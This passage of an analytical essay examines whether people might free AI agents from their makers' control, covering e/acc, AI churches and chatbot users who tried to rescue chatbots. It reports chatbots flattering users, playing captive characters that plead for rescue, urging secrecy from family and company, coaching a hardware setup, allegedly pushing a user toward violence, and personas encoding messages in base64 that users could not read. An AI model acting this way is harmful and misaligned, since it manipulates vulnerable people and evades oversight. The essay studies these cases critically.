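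This is why e/acc supports open-weight models. Verdon wants them to stay close behind the leading companies' models, so that "every kid in their mom's basement" can work with AI. He complained that President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, would make everybody register their graphics processors. The order was much narrower. It required reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, more than any model was known to have used, and from owners of very large computing clusters. It asked officials to consult the public about open weights. Still, Verdon's general worry is reasonable, because rules that a big company can easily afford to follow may be too expensive for a graduate student.

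Finally, Verdon wants cheap, powerful computing hardware to be everywhere, and not only in a few companies' data centres. This could reduce the danger of someone bribing or threatening the few people able to stop a system, but if nobody could stop it, mistakes would be dangerous too. It could also matter a great deal to somebody trying to free an agent, because the agent would depend much less on hosting companies. Verdon doesn't propose using the hardware this way, and every chip would still have an owner, but e/acc might help a liberator more by making the tools available than by persuading anyone to use them.

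### Has anyone in e/acc called for agents without owners?

The *Notes* do not call on followers to set AI agents free. The closest passage is a statement that e/acc believes in "letting the intelligent meta-organism system dynamically adapt by itself". The system is human civilisation, and the example is leaving the free market to find uses for a new technology, though out of context the statement sounds like a demand to free an AI.

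Verdon came closer to the idea when Lex Fridman asked him on his podcast about armies of bots run by language models. He said that freedom of speech would give the models freedom of thought, and that they would eventually have good points to make about how to steer civilisation. "Why should we restrict free speech to biological intelligences only?" he asked. But a model could have free speech while its owner kept the power to shut it down. Verdon also agreed that platforms should certify which accounts are human and clearly identify the bots.

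He thinks whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He expects this to make AI safe without much regulation, because customers who might be sued won't buy unreliable products. Under that rule, someone who released an agent would be liable for everything it did afterwards, even though they could no longer stop it. The rule would do less to deter someone who released an agent anonymously, or whose agent did more damage than they could pay for.

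Dan Hendrycks, one of the critics who warn that accelerationists might release an AI, argues that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Fridman also raised this argument, and Verdon replied that people are selecting AIs much as their ancestors turned wolves into dogs. People run the models that are useful to them, so the useful ones spread. This is a fair point about AI products, but it depends on humans deciding which AIs run. They wouldn't decide that for a freed agent, which might do well by stealing instead of being useful.

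Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) has another of the movement's ideas in its headline, a "Second Amendment for AI". The US Second Amendment protects people's right to keep guns. By analogy, this one would protect people's right to keep AI as something they own, and would give the AI itself no rights.

Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, from March 2026. The outline from a16z crypto gives almost 19 minutes to "Autonomous agents and artificial life", but doesn't record what either man thought anyone should do about them.

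### Humans as masters, partners or a stage

The best-known text from the strand that expects humans to benefit is Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from October 2023. Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), called technology "the glory of human ambition and achievement". Fortune (2023) noted that he mentioned regulation only in a list of enemies that included corruption, monopolies and "regulatory capture", meaning companies' control of the officials who regulate them. He borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but rejected Land's conclusion, insisting that the machine is not anti-human and that "all the machines work for us". He also wrote that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology" (Fortune, 2023).

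Nobody who believes that should want an agent that people can't control. Andreessen also doesn't seem to think AIs have interests of their own. The podcast conversation *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) discusses why AI is best understood as code. He gave a grant to an AI agent in 2024, but the agent's developer still controlled it.

Verdon's position is harder to classify. When Fridman asked whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans, he said humans would most likely augment themselves with AI, which he thought had already started with phones. He expected augmented humans to live alongside AIs with no connection to biology, and he wasn't sure that pure AI would beat humans combined with AI. He also said the world would converge on whatever arrangement of matter or information "leads to maximal growth".

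So Verdon predicts that humans will still be around, mainly because he expects them to be useful for growth. He might be right, but suppose unaided AIs grew faster, and humans were using land and electricity that the AIs could use better. Andreessen's manifesto would give its readers a reason to object to the AIs taking those resources, but the *Notes* would give them a reason to accept it. Verdon's concern for future humans is also a reason to object, but he doesn't say whether it should outweigh the reason to accept. The encyclopedia article *Effective accelerationism* reports that Ellen Huet of Bloomberg News found some of these ideas "deeply unsettling", especially the view that natural selection could lead AI to replace us as the dominant species.

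Indifference to human survival still doesn't give anyone much reason to free an agent. Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by energy use. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts. A server with eight of the chips that AI companies used in 2023 draws about 10,000 watts, so an agent that kept one busy would account for about one part in two billion of humanity's total. It would use the same electricity whether or not a person controlled it. Someone who cared only about growth would do far more by building a power station.

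### How much of this is a joke?

Verdon has written that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". When asked whether e/acc was a cult, he said it was fun and rebellious and described its style as "meta-irony", which leaves the audience unsure whether the speaker is serious. Followers talk about thermodynamics as their god, but they have no ceremonies or religious dress.

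He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the humour deliberately camouflaged what he considers deep truths, because it's very hard to argue with a cartoon frog and take yourself seriously. He also described e/acc as a counterweight to the caution he saw in Silicon Valley, and said that the best balance between centralised and decentralised power is always somewhere in the middle. That suggests reading the more extreme slogans as an opening bid in a negotiation. His views on regulation and open-source AI are better evidence of what he wants, since he argued for them at length without jokes.

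Molly White's essay *Effective obfuscation*, in Citation Needed, is more dismissive. She thinks e/acc is a thin philosophical cover for the technology industry's usual impulses. The movement's conclusions suit anyone who sells AI hardware or invests in AI companies, and Verdon wrote its founding text around the time he started his own AI company. That doesn't prove he is insincere, since people often go into business because they believe in something. But if White is right, that is mildly reassuring, because setting agents free could cause a public backlash that would be bad for business.

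The joking is riskier when readers can't tell which parts are jokes. E/acc has no formal organisation, and Verdon says he shouldn't control it and that people are free to "fork" it (start their own version). Anyone can leave or disagree, which makes it less like a cult. But if someone took the thermodynamic god literally and decided to serve it by freeing an agent, no leader would have the authority to forbid it.

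### What the movement has done

Most of what e/acc's leaders and allies have done in public is speech or advocacy, which puts it at level 0 or 1.

| Activity | Level |
|---|---|
| Verdon's posts about the thermodynamic god | 0 |
| Interviews and debates against AI regulation and in favour of open-source AI | 1 |
| Donations to politicians and political groups that favour light rules on AI | 1 |
| Founding AI companies or investing in them | None, because the money goes to a company and not to an agent |
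| Andreessen's grant to an AI agent | 2 |

The investors had more political influence than the people making memes. Andreessen and other investors close to e/acc backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election, and some of them gave money to help him win. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on electing candidates who oppose strict AI rules. The firm had also led a large investment in December 2023 in Mistral, a French company with several open-weight models.

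E/acc was not responsible for all of this. Investors in a new industry usually oppose regulation, and Trump had his own reasons for wanting to undo Biden's policies. But these investors adopted the movement's cheerful vocabulary and brought the movement a much bigger audience. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (April 2026) presented Verdon's debate with Buterin to the firm's followers, and the firm has another episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause".

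Buterin supports acceleration but wants it done carefully, because he thinks humanity could otherwise lose control. He calls his position d/acc, for defensive or decentralised acceleration, and Verdon describes it as a middle ground between e/acc and its critics.

So far, e/acc's leading figures have had good reasons to stick to ordinary politics and business. They can start companies, fund candidates and put their case to powerful people, and the American government has already done some of what they wanted. They would have a lot to lose by releasing an agent. An anonymous follower with a graphics card and no investors has much less to lose, but he would still need a reason from e/acc to give up control of a machine he could use to build something.

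## What have AI-worshipping churches and movements taught and done?

A worshipper might gladly give up control of a machine, while an accelerationist wants to use it and so has little reason to. People who revere something don't usually think they are entitled to own it or switch it off, and believers have often made large sacrifices for their gods.

How a worshipper would treat an AI depends on whether they think the machine god already exists. Some AI-devotional movements teach that a machine god is coming and that people should prepare for it. Their followers can pray and wait patiently. Others add that the god will remember who helped, so it is wise to win its favour early. Their followers can help build it, or at least speak well of it. A believer could also think that a divine or conscious machine already exists and that its makers are holding it captive. Of these beliefs, only the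 last implies that anyone should release an AI.

### Way of the Future

The first church of AI was Anthony Levandowski's Way of the Future. Levandowski is an engineer who co-founded Google's self-driving car project. Some accounts date the church to 2015 and others to 2017. It legally began in September 2015, when he filed papers with the state of California, according to the design magazine Dezeen. But he didn't draft the bylaws until 17 May 2017, according to The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, and the public first heard of the church that September, after the journalist Mark Harris found the filings and wrote about them in Wired.

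The California papers gave its mission as developing and promoting "the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and improving society by worshipping it. Levandowski told the US tax authority, the IRS, much the same. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) quotes wording that dedicated the church to the "realization, acceptance, and worship" of such a Godhead. PJ Media's *Ex-Google Executive Registers First Church of AI With IRS* (2017) adds that the filings promised workshops and educational programmes around San Francisco Bay later that year.

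The church's 2015 tax return lists no income, no assets and no charitable activities, according to Siviq, a website that displays data from nonprofits' tax returns. The church's accountant signed the return only in October 2017. It lists Levandowski as "dean", working five unpaid hours a week, and two other officers. One was Lior Ron, who had co-founded the self-driving truck company Otto with Levandowski. Ron had told Forbes earlier in October 2017 that he hadn't known about his role in the church.

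The church's timing made people suspicious. In February 2017, Google's self-driving car company had sued Uber, Levandowski's new employer, accusing him of taking 14,000 confidential files. On 16 May, Uber threatened in writing to fire him if he didn't cooperate. The next day he drafted the church's bylaws, which kept him in charge until he resigned or died. Some commentators wondered whether the church was a joke or a way to avoid tax. It would have sheltered only a small part of his money, since it never seems to have held much more than $175,000, and The Revealer reports that Google had given him more than $120 million in incentive payments. The anthropologist Webb Keane told The Revealer that only Levandowski could say whether he was sincere, and that someone can start out sincere and become manipulative, or the reverse.

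### What Levandowski taught

Levandowski explained his theology to Harris in a second Wired article that November, which Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017) quotes at length. He argued that humans run the planet because we are smarter than other animals and can build tools and apply rules, and that if something much smarter comes along, it will take over. He called this "the Transition". He wanted control to pass peacefully and serenely from humans to "whatever", and to make sure that the "whatever" would know who had helped it.

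The last part makes this a doctrine of winning the machine's favour. Levandowski asked whether people would rather be pets or livestock, since we feed and groom our pets but treat an animal that bites us differently. He hoped the machine would see humans as its "beloved elders" and let them keep some rights. This seems optimistic, because people look after pets for their company, not out of gratitude for any help the pets' ancestors gave humans in taking over the planet. A machine might feel no gratitude, or it might be grateful only to the few engineers who built it and not to people who only prayed.

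He didn't expect people to control such a machine permanently. "Part of it being smarter than us means it will decide how it evolves," he said, adding that we could at least decide how to act around it. He was making a prediction about a machine he described as a billion times smarter than the smartest human, and he didn't tell anyone to release anything. He also compared the work ahead to raising a gifted child, and said that people should think hard about the right way to raise a god.

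Levandowski mostly asked believers to tell their friends, who should join and tell their own friends, because "the idea needs to spread before the technology". He was writing a scripture called *The Manual* and planned to add liturgies and places of worship. The Patheos article, written by a Christian, called all this old-fashioned animism, in which people make a god and then become afraid of it. That comparison is a little unfair to Levandowski, who rejected the supernatural and claimed only that the machine would be powerful. But it does identify something odd in his position, since he proposed to appease a being that people didn't have to build.

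### The closure and the relaunch

Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it. The Revealer says the church closed after the pardon, but Axios, relying on TechCrunch's reading of state and federal records, says it dissolved at the end of 2020. The press learned of the closure in February 2021, which is probably why other accounts give that year.

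The church, which was founded to worship a machine, gave its savings of $175,172 to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which fights for civil rights in court. Levandowski said that the George Floyd protests had inspired him and that he admired the fund's work on criminal justice. Siviq's figures also show the church's assets falling from $175,172 to nothing in 2020. They list only $33,674 in expenses for that year, too little to include the gift, but the website hasn't fully processed the return.

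In November 2023 Levandowski told Bloomberg that he was restarting his church and that "a couple thousand people" were joining him. Epstein recounts in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that he spoke of worshipping "things that can see everything, be everywhere, know everything". DailyAI's *Levandowski relaunches his “Way of the Future” AI church* (2023) describes the aim as helping people form a "spiritual connection" with AI. Levandowski also presented the church as a way to give people in rural America a say in how companies build the technology.

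Nobody has confirmed that the couple of thousand people exist. A reporter for The Revealer looked for them in 2024 and found a Reddit group of 342 members, including the reporter, but couldn't establish whether Levandowski had anything to do with it. The moderator declined an interview because "it tells me not to speak to the press", and said that "it" didn't mean a press team. One of the group's weekly prayers, from October 2024, came from the Infinite Backrooms, a website of long conversations between copies of an AI model. The prayer's speaker claimed to be "a force that cannot be contained by the fragile illusions of control".

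That prayer is the closest thing in the church's history to a belief in a captive AI, and it came from an anonymous group that may not be part of the church. As far as is publicly known, Way of the Future had not held a service by 2026, and there is no sign that it ever built an AI, paid for one or gave one anything. Chin and colleagues chose the church as their example of AI religion, but it is a better example of how filing a form can bring a person a lot of press coverage. It reaches level 1 on the scale because Levandowski asked people to spread the word and help shape the technology.

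### Roko's basilisk

Fear is another reason to seek a future god's favour. Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks the most influential idea of this kind is Roko's basilisk, named after a user of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Roko imagined a superintelligent AI that wants to do as much good as possible. It can do more good the sooner it exists, so it punishes everyone who knew it might exist but didn't do all they could to create it. Anyone who understands the argument therefore has a reason to help create it, even if they find the idea horrible. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, eventually banned the subject and said it had done psychological damage to some readers.

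A well-known flaw in the argument is that once the AI exists, torturing people can't make it exist any earlier, so an AI that wanted to do good would have no reason to torture them. A defender can reply that the AI might carry out its threats as a matter of policy, because people could have predicted that it would. But people today can't inspect a future AI's policies, only imagine them, and they can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes anyone who rushed to build it.

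Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, has compared the basilisk with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because heaven is worth so much more than anything they would give up. The usual objection to Pascal is that there are many possible gods and they want different things. This objection is even stronger against freeing an agent today to please a future AI. The future AI might appreciate kindness to earlier AIs. It might also see the agent as a rival, or blame the release for strict new laws that delayed its own arrival, so a frightened believer would be safer giving money to an AI company.

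It's also unclear how many people believe in the basilisk. Epstein admits that many who talk about such gods may not be serious, and the thought experiment's fame doesn't show that anyone believes in it.

### Movements that wait

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the standard account of the hope that machines will bring a new world in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He compared the writings of Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that both groups of writers feel trapped in a world of ignorance and death and expect a new one soon, where they will live in better bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, this means living as minds running on machines. They also differ from the ancient writers in holding that evolution or technological progress, rather than God, guarantees this future.

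Believers who think the outcome is guaranteed don't have to do anything dangerous to bring it about. Theta Noir, an art and spiritual collective whose co-founders include the filmmaker Mika Johnson, expects a superintelligence called MENA to arrive and lead humanity into a better age. In the meantime it makes music, symbols and rituals, all of which are level 0. It's hard to say how many people take part or how many of them see it as art.

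Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist and writer, started the Turing Church as a loose online community for people who think science can fulfill the promises of religion. In his book *Tales of the Turing Church*, he hopes that our descendants will travel to the stars, meet gods or become gods themselves, and bring back the dead with technology we can't yet imagine. In this theology, AI matters because it may help people do these things, and a chatbot in 2026 isn't sacred. The group's members have mostly written and talked to one another, which is again level 0.

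Some believers hold these hopes within an older church. Lincoln Cannon, a leading thinker among the Mormon transhumanists, told Epstein that he considers the Christian resurrection of the dead and the coming technological "singularity" (the point at which machines overtake human intelligence) to be the same thing. He distinguished himself from Kurzweil, who would say that God doesn't exist yet. Cannon already believes in God, so he doesn't need an AI to become one.

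Other churches use AI without revering it, so their congregations don't belong in a count of AI worshippers. In June 2023, hundreds of people in a German Lutheran church listened to a service that ChatGPT had largely written, with an avatar on a screen above the altar. That October, Jay Cooper, a pastor in Texas, had ChatGPT write a Sunday service and told The Revealer that the service lacked soul.

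Robotheism, a small and mostly online movement, teaches that AI already is God, or is the form in which God is now appearing. Its followers make videos and argue with strangers, which is level 0, or level 1 when they ask people to act on this belief.

### Terasem and the computer that hired a lawyer

Terasem is the most practical of these movements, and the only one whose founder has spent years working on machine rights. Martine Rothblatt, who also founded Sirius Satellite Radio and the drug company United Therapeutics, started it in 2004 with her wife Bina. Its four core beliefs are that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. The third means roughly that people are building God as they make technology more knowing, powerful and kind. Members may keep their existing religion.

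Terasem's main practice is making a "mindfile", a collection of a person's photos, videos, writings and answers to questions about their personality. Terasem hopes that future software will be able to turn the file into a conscious copy of the person. Its free mindfile service, LifeNaut, has attracted tens of thousands of accounts, though that number is a poor measure of how many people share Terasem's beliefs. Terasem also commissioned Bina48, a talking robot head based on interviews with Bina Rothblatt.

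In 2003, before founding the movement, Rothblatt took part in a mock trial at a lawyers' conference in San Francisco. In the fictional case, a company planned to shut down an intelligent computer that answered customers' questions. The computer found out and emailed lawyers for help. Rothblatt argued its case, asking the court to stop the company from unplugging it. The jury, drawn from the audience, sided with the computer, but the judge set the verdict aside and said the question should go to a legislature.

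In this story about a captive AI, the heroine goes to court. A legal victory would be very different from a release. If a computer had rights, its owner would no longer be entitled to unplug it, so it would be partly free. But people have rights too, and the police can still arrest them for robbing a bank. Someone who wants AIs to have the legal standing of people wants them to live under the law, whereas an agent on an anonymous server would live outside it.

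Terasem's work on machine rights is at level 1. Bina48, a robot head that its owners take to conferences, doesn't raise it to level 2 because it is more like a talking portrait than an agent.

### Crustafarianism

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers and connect to a language model and to their email and other accounts. OpenClaw's mascot is a lobster. Within days, an owner announced on X that while he slept his agent had founded a religion called Crustafarianism, with a website, scriptures and 43 prophets.

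Its tenets give religious meaning to the ordinary problems of an AI agent. "Memory is sacred" makes sense for a program that loses track of a conversation when it gets too long and has to save notes to files. "The shell is mutable" is a call to change, as a lobster does when it moults. Another tenet is that agents should "serve without subservience". This is the closest the religion comes to demanding freedom, but agents are still expected to serve, and a human assistant could follow the same principle.

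It is unclear how much of this the agents came up with themselves. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that around 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, an average of about 88 each. The site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so a human could post by sending it a simple command. For a time, a badly configured database let outsiders edit other accounts' posts. People were also trading a cryptocurrency named after the site, so some of them could make money from anything that attracted attention.

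Ning Li's paper *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to measure how much humans influenced the agents posting on Moltbook. An OpenClaw agent left alone checks for things to do at regular intervals, so its posts should follow a steady rhythm. When a person steps in, the rhythm breaks. Using this test, Li classed about 15% of the agents as autonomous and about 55% as influenced by humans, with the rest unclear. Li could not trace any of the site's viral episodes to a clearly autonomous agent.

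This is good evidence that humans were heavily involved, but it doesn't show that humans wrote the scriptures. We would see a broken rhythm whether the owner typed every word or just typed "start a religion" and left the agent to write the rest. The second seems quite plausible. Language models were trained on many scriptures and forum jokes, and a model with a lobster for a mascot and an audience of other models could easily produce something like Crustafarianism after a little prompting. But a text like that is weak evidence of whether an agent wants anything, or of what it wants.

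The humans were probably mostly joking. The church's name recalls Pastafarianism, the parody religion whose god is made of spaghetti. But in a study of people who tweeted that they had been "blessed by the algorithm", Singler found that religious language about AI can be partly a joke and still affect how people think about the technology. Someone who joins a lobster church for fun could come to find it natural to talk about an agent's soul.

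The owners gave their agents a computer and accounts and let them post with little supervision. That is level 2, as it was for the user who ran ChaosGPT, although the owners wanted a useful assistant or an amusing story. Each owner could still close the program. According to press accounts, an agent became a prophet by running a script from the church's website that changed its settings. This did not make the agent freer, since the script let a stranger tell it how to behave.

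| Movement | What it teaches about AI | Known following | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way of the Future | A god is coming and will favour those who helped it | Founder claimed about 2,000; a possibly unrelated Reddit group had 342 | 1 |
| Theta Noir | A benevolent superintelligence is coming | Unknown | 0 |
| Turing Church | Technology may lead people to gods and raise the dead | A loose online community | 0 |
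| Terasem | People are building God, and conscious machines deserve rights | Tens of thousands of mindfile accounts, believers unknown | 1 |
| Robotheism | AI already is God | Unknown, mostly online | 0 or 1 |
| Crustafarianism | An agent's memory is sacred | Dozens of agent "prophets", human believers unknown | 2, without evidence of a religious motive |

### Can a god be a captive?

None of these movements tells its members to free an AI, perhaps for theological as well as practical reasons. A god is supposed to be powerful, so an AI that a company can switch off or use to write advertising copy falls short of being one. A Robotheist who believes that AI is almighty should expect it to leave whenever it likes, without needing a volunteer to rent it a server.

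Religions have found ways around this problem before. Some ancient Gnostics taught that a spark of the divine was trapped in the material world and had to escape. In the Kabbalah of Isaac Luria, a sixteenth-century Jewish mystic, divine sparks fell into the world when the vessels holding God's light broke, and people help to release them by prayer and good deeds. A believer in AI could easily adapt these teachings to say that the spark is in a data centre. They would then believe that it is captive now and that they have a religious duty to free it. The prayer about "the fragile illusions of control" is already somewhat similar in mood.

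But people don't need that much theology to want to free a chatbot. Most individuals who have tried it acted for a character they had come to know in conversation. People more easily feel that a friend is imprisoned than that God is, and a chatbot's messages can include direct pleas for help.

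## Can a chatbot persuade people to free it?

Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, was the first well-known person to act on a chatbot's behalf. In 2022, while testing LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, he came to believe that it was a person. He then did much what Martine Rothblatt had done in her mock trial, but with a real computer program and a real lawyer.

### A lawyer for LaMDA

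Lemoine published an interview with LaMDA that June. He told the model he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Dazed, a culture magazine, quotes the reply: "Absolutely. I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." But his question had practically supplied the answer, because language models learn to continue a text plausibly, and "yes" is the most plausible reply to a sympathetic question like that. To learn much from the exchange, Lemoine would have had to ask the opposite question just as warmly and see whether the answer changed.

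Lemoine said Google's managers laughed when he raised the matter. The company put him on leave for publishing the conversations, which according to TechSpot broke its confidentiality rules. Critics also accused him of hiring a lawyer for LaMDA. He replied that LaMDA had asked for one and that he had only introduced them (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). In an interview quoted by Futurism, he said he had invited a lawyer to his house to talk to LaMDA, which then "chose to retain his services".

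Lemoine said that the lawyer began filing papers for LaMDA and that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter. Google denies sending one. The lawyer later backed off, apparently worried about losing his licence. No court ruled on LaMDA's status, and Google fired Lemoine that summer, according to Fortune (2023). Lemoine had worked at the company that held the model, but no account suggests that he tried to copy it. He relied on publicity and the law, which puts him at level 1.

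### A computer in the basement

James, a married father in upstate New York who works in technology, went further. He asked reporters to use only his middle name. In Gold's *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, which CNN published in September 2025, James describes nine weeks in which he believed that ChatGPT, which he called Eu, was sentient. By June 2025 he was trying to "free the digital God from its prison" by moving it to a computer in his basement.

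He spent nearly $1,000 on the computer, according to Gold, or $900 according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). He admitted that what he built was "very slightly cool" but nothing like the conscious companion he had imagined. He gave up after reading a New York Times article about Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto whose long conversations with ChatGPT had been much like his.

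James was trying to put the chatbot beyond its maker's control, which makes this a level 3 attempt. But even if it had worked, James would still have had a good deal of power over the AI, because it would have been on a computer he could unplug. He seems to have thought of himself as its rescuer and host.

Joe Ceccanti, of Oregon, tried to create an independent AI on a home server, but there is no public sign that he got one running. His wife, Kate Fox, said he had used ChatGPT for years without trouble before becoming convinced in the spring of 2025 that it was sentient. He died that August. In November, Fox sued OpenAI, in one of a group of lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had caused mental health crises and deaths. OpenAI told NPR that the cases were "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". The complaint gives one side's account and can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

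Another lawsuit describes a more dangerous attempt. In March 2026 a father sued Google over the death of his son, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who called the company's Gemini chatbot his wife. According to the Wall Street Journal, the suit claims that Gavalas went on several real-world missions to secure a body for the chatbot. On one of them, the suit alleges, he drove to a storage centre near Miami's airport armed with knives, ready to cause an accident that would free the chatbot from what the Miami Herald called "digital captivity". If this is true, he might have killed strangers in an attempt that could never have freed the chatbot. The missions failed, and he died in October 2025. Google says that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, but that AI models are not perfect.

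### Why the model stayed where it was

None of these people could have moved the model they were talking to, because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Users' messages go to those computers and only the replies come back, so the model's weights never leave the company. The chatbot can't send the weights either, because it has no access to the file that stores them.

James spent hours pasting commands and small programs from ChatGPT into his new computer. These could have installed an open-weight model, but not the model he wanted to rescue. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, but ChatGPT didn't run on either. The code could also have connected his computer to OpenAI's service, but then OpenAI would still have been running the model and could have cut him off.

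The computer would also have had too little memory to run the model. OpenAI hasn't said how large the model was, but 200 billion parameters would be modest for a leading system. At one byte each, they would take up 200 gigabytes, and a graphics card that fits a $900 budget typically has 16 gigabytes of memory or less.

A chatbot's character is much easier to move than its weights. The character is mostly text, such as a name, a way of talking and a record of past conversations, and a user can paste that text into another model. One reader of the forum LessWrong, who had spent months in an altered mental state while talking to ChatGPT, reported bringing out the same character in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to drop the role.

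So what James could have saved depends on whether he thought Eu was the model or the character. He had no chance of saving the model, but a small open-weight model in his basement could have played the character, probably badly. It is not clear why that would free the character, since a novelist's character doesn't become free when another novelist borrows it.

### How a conversation becomes a rescue

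Nobody has published an experiment in which a chatbot tries to talk people into freeing it. The best evidence is the recollections and chat logs of people like James and Brooks, which suggest a fairly regular sequence.

The persuasion usually starts with flattery. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which replies are good, and people tend to like praise and agreement. When Brooks objected that he hadn't finished high school and could hardly be making mathematical discoveries, ChatGPT told him that was probably why it was great that someone like him was making them. James told NPR that he "got dopamine from every prompt".

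Memory makes the chatbot seem like one continuous person. In April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats. James didn't know this and had been giving ChatGPT files of their old conversations so it could continue them. He was shocked when it remembered those conversations without the files. "And that's when I was like, I need to get you out of here," he told Gold.

It is easy to get a language model to claim it is conscious, because its training text contains many stories about machines that become conscious. A user who asks philosophical questions about the nature of AI has in effect written the opening of such a story. James now thinks an earlier conversation about sentience led ChatGPT to start role-playing without his noticing. Each reply only had to fit what came before it, so the story could grow more dramatic without anyone planning it.

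Next comes a plea for help, or something the user takes for one. The Gavalas lawsuit alleges a very direct plea. It says Gemini convinced him he had been chosen to lead a war to free it, according to the ABA Journal, a magazine for American lawyers. In James's case, the published excerpts don't include a plea, and he may have inferred the danger himself. A plea has a strong effect because it shifts the question from whether a chatbot is conscious, which nobody can settle, to what to do when someone is trapped and asks for help, which most people think they know.

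The rescue also seems to require secrecy, which cuts people off from those most likely to notice that something is wrong. James hid his plan from OpenAI because the company could have shut the chatbot down, and he told his wife that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. ChatGPT called this "disarming" and said "it buys us time". According to his father's complaint, Gavalas came to believe that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

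Finally, ChatGPT gave James practical help, telling him what to buy and where, and coaching him through the installation. It did this well, and seeing more and more working software on his computer must have made the rest of the story easier to believe. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, and James's lasted for hours at a time.

A chatbot that flatters its user, stays in character and answers technical questions can lead the user to attempt a rescue if its character is a prisoner, whether or not the chatbot wants freedom.

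### What spiral personas ask for

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), LessWrong writer Adele Lopez describes searching through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out how common such characters were. Lopez worked without AI assistance in case an AI sabotaged the search. Many users were posting on behalf of what Lopez called spiral personas, chatbot characters that claimed to have awakened and kept writing about spirals, recursion and consciousness.

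Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, then a sudden boom that April, mainly among users of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The typical user announced that their AI had woken up, began posting with it as a "dyad", and within a couple of months was working on a project the persona had proposed. The common projects fit the scale of action as follows.

| Project | What the user does | Level |
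|---|---|---|
| "Seeds" | Posts short prompts that bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots | 1 |
| "Spores" | Saves a description of one persona so that another chat or model can continue it | None, because a text file is not an agent |
| Communities | Sets up a forum or website about the personas' quasi-religion, Spiralism | 1 |
| Manifestos | Posts long texts, often in the hope that future models will learn from them | 0 or 1 |
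| AI rights | Campaigns for legal or moral protection for AIs | 1 |

Some users also carried messages between two personas. In one case the personas switched to base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, so their users probably couldn't read what they were copying. Lopez decoded the messages and found, among other things, commitments to non-violence and to preserving life. Other personas produced plans for replacing our civilisation, which Lopez considered very silly.

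Lopez doesn't describe anyone setting up an agent that nobody could stop. The closest thing was that personas often suggested moving to another company's model, but that company would then be in charge.

The study has serious limits. Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. Lopez looked only at people who posted in public, did no interviews and had few full transcripts. This method was also badly suited to finding people like James, whose plan depended on secrecy. Personas that prompt users to post on Reddit are easy to find, and the posts help them spread. The search would miss a persona that prompts its user to set up a secret server in the basement, because the user wouldn't post about it.

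Lopez calls most of these personas parasites because they spread themselves while feeding their users' false beliefs. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, examines what the comparison would predict. One of Lopez's readers thought "misguided altruism" was a better description. Someone who believed that a humanlike being was in desperate trouble, and that posting strange text on Reddit would help, might well post it. Lopez replied that self-importance, which the AI had encouraged, also played a part. The reader's explanation still seems right to me, and it is more worrying, because someone trying to help a friend may be willing to do more than post.

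### The rights groups

Some of these conversations led to organised advocacy. Lopez found many Reddit communities devoted to AI sentience. Lopez also found that the personas' demands were similar enough for one "AI Bill of Rights" to cover most of them. Lopez was most comfortable with this kind of project because unhappy groups normally improve their position by campaigning openly.

The United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR) grew directly out of a conversation between Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, and a ChatGPT persona called Maya, with which he founded the group. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that three humans and seven AIs led it. UFAIR wants to protect any AI that might be conscious from deletion and forced obedience, though it doesn't claim that every AI is conscious.

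The users who had the most success only wanted to keep a model available. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, many users grieved as if for a friend or lover, and they protested so loudly that the company brought it back within days. They wanted OpenAI to keep running the model on its own servers, which is almost the opposite of freeing it. Someone who mainly fears deletion has good reason to want a rich company to stay in charge, because a freed agent stops existing when it can't pay for its server.

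This advocacy is weakest in its evidence for what the AIs want. The advocates rely on what the personas write, and a persona tends to reflect its user. Lopez found a few personas that opposed Spiralism, apparently because their users did.

### How persuasive is AI?

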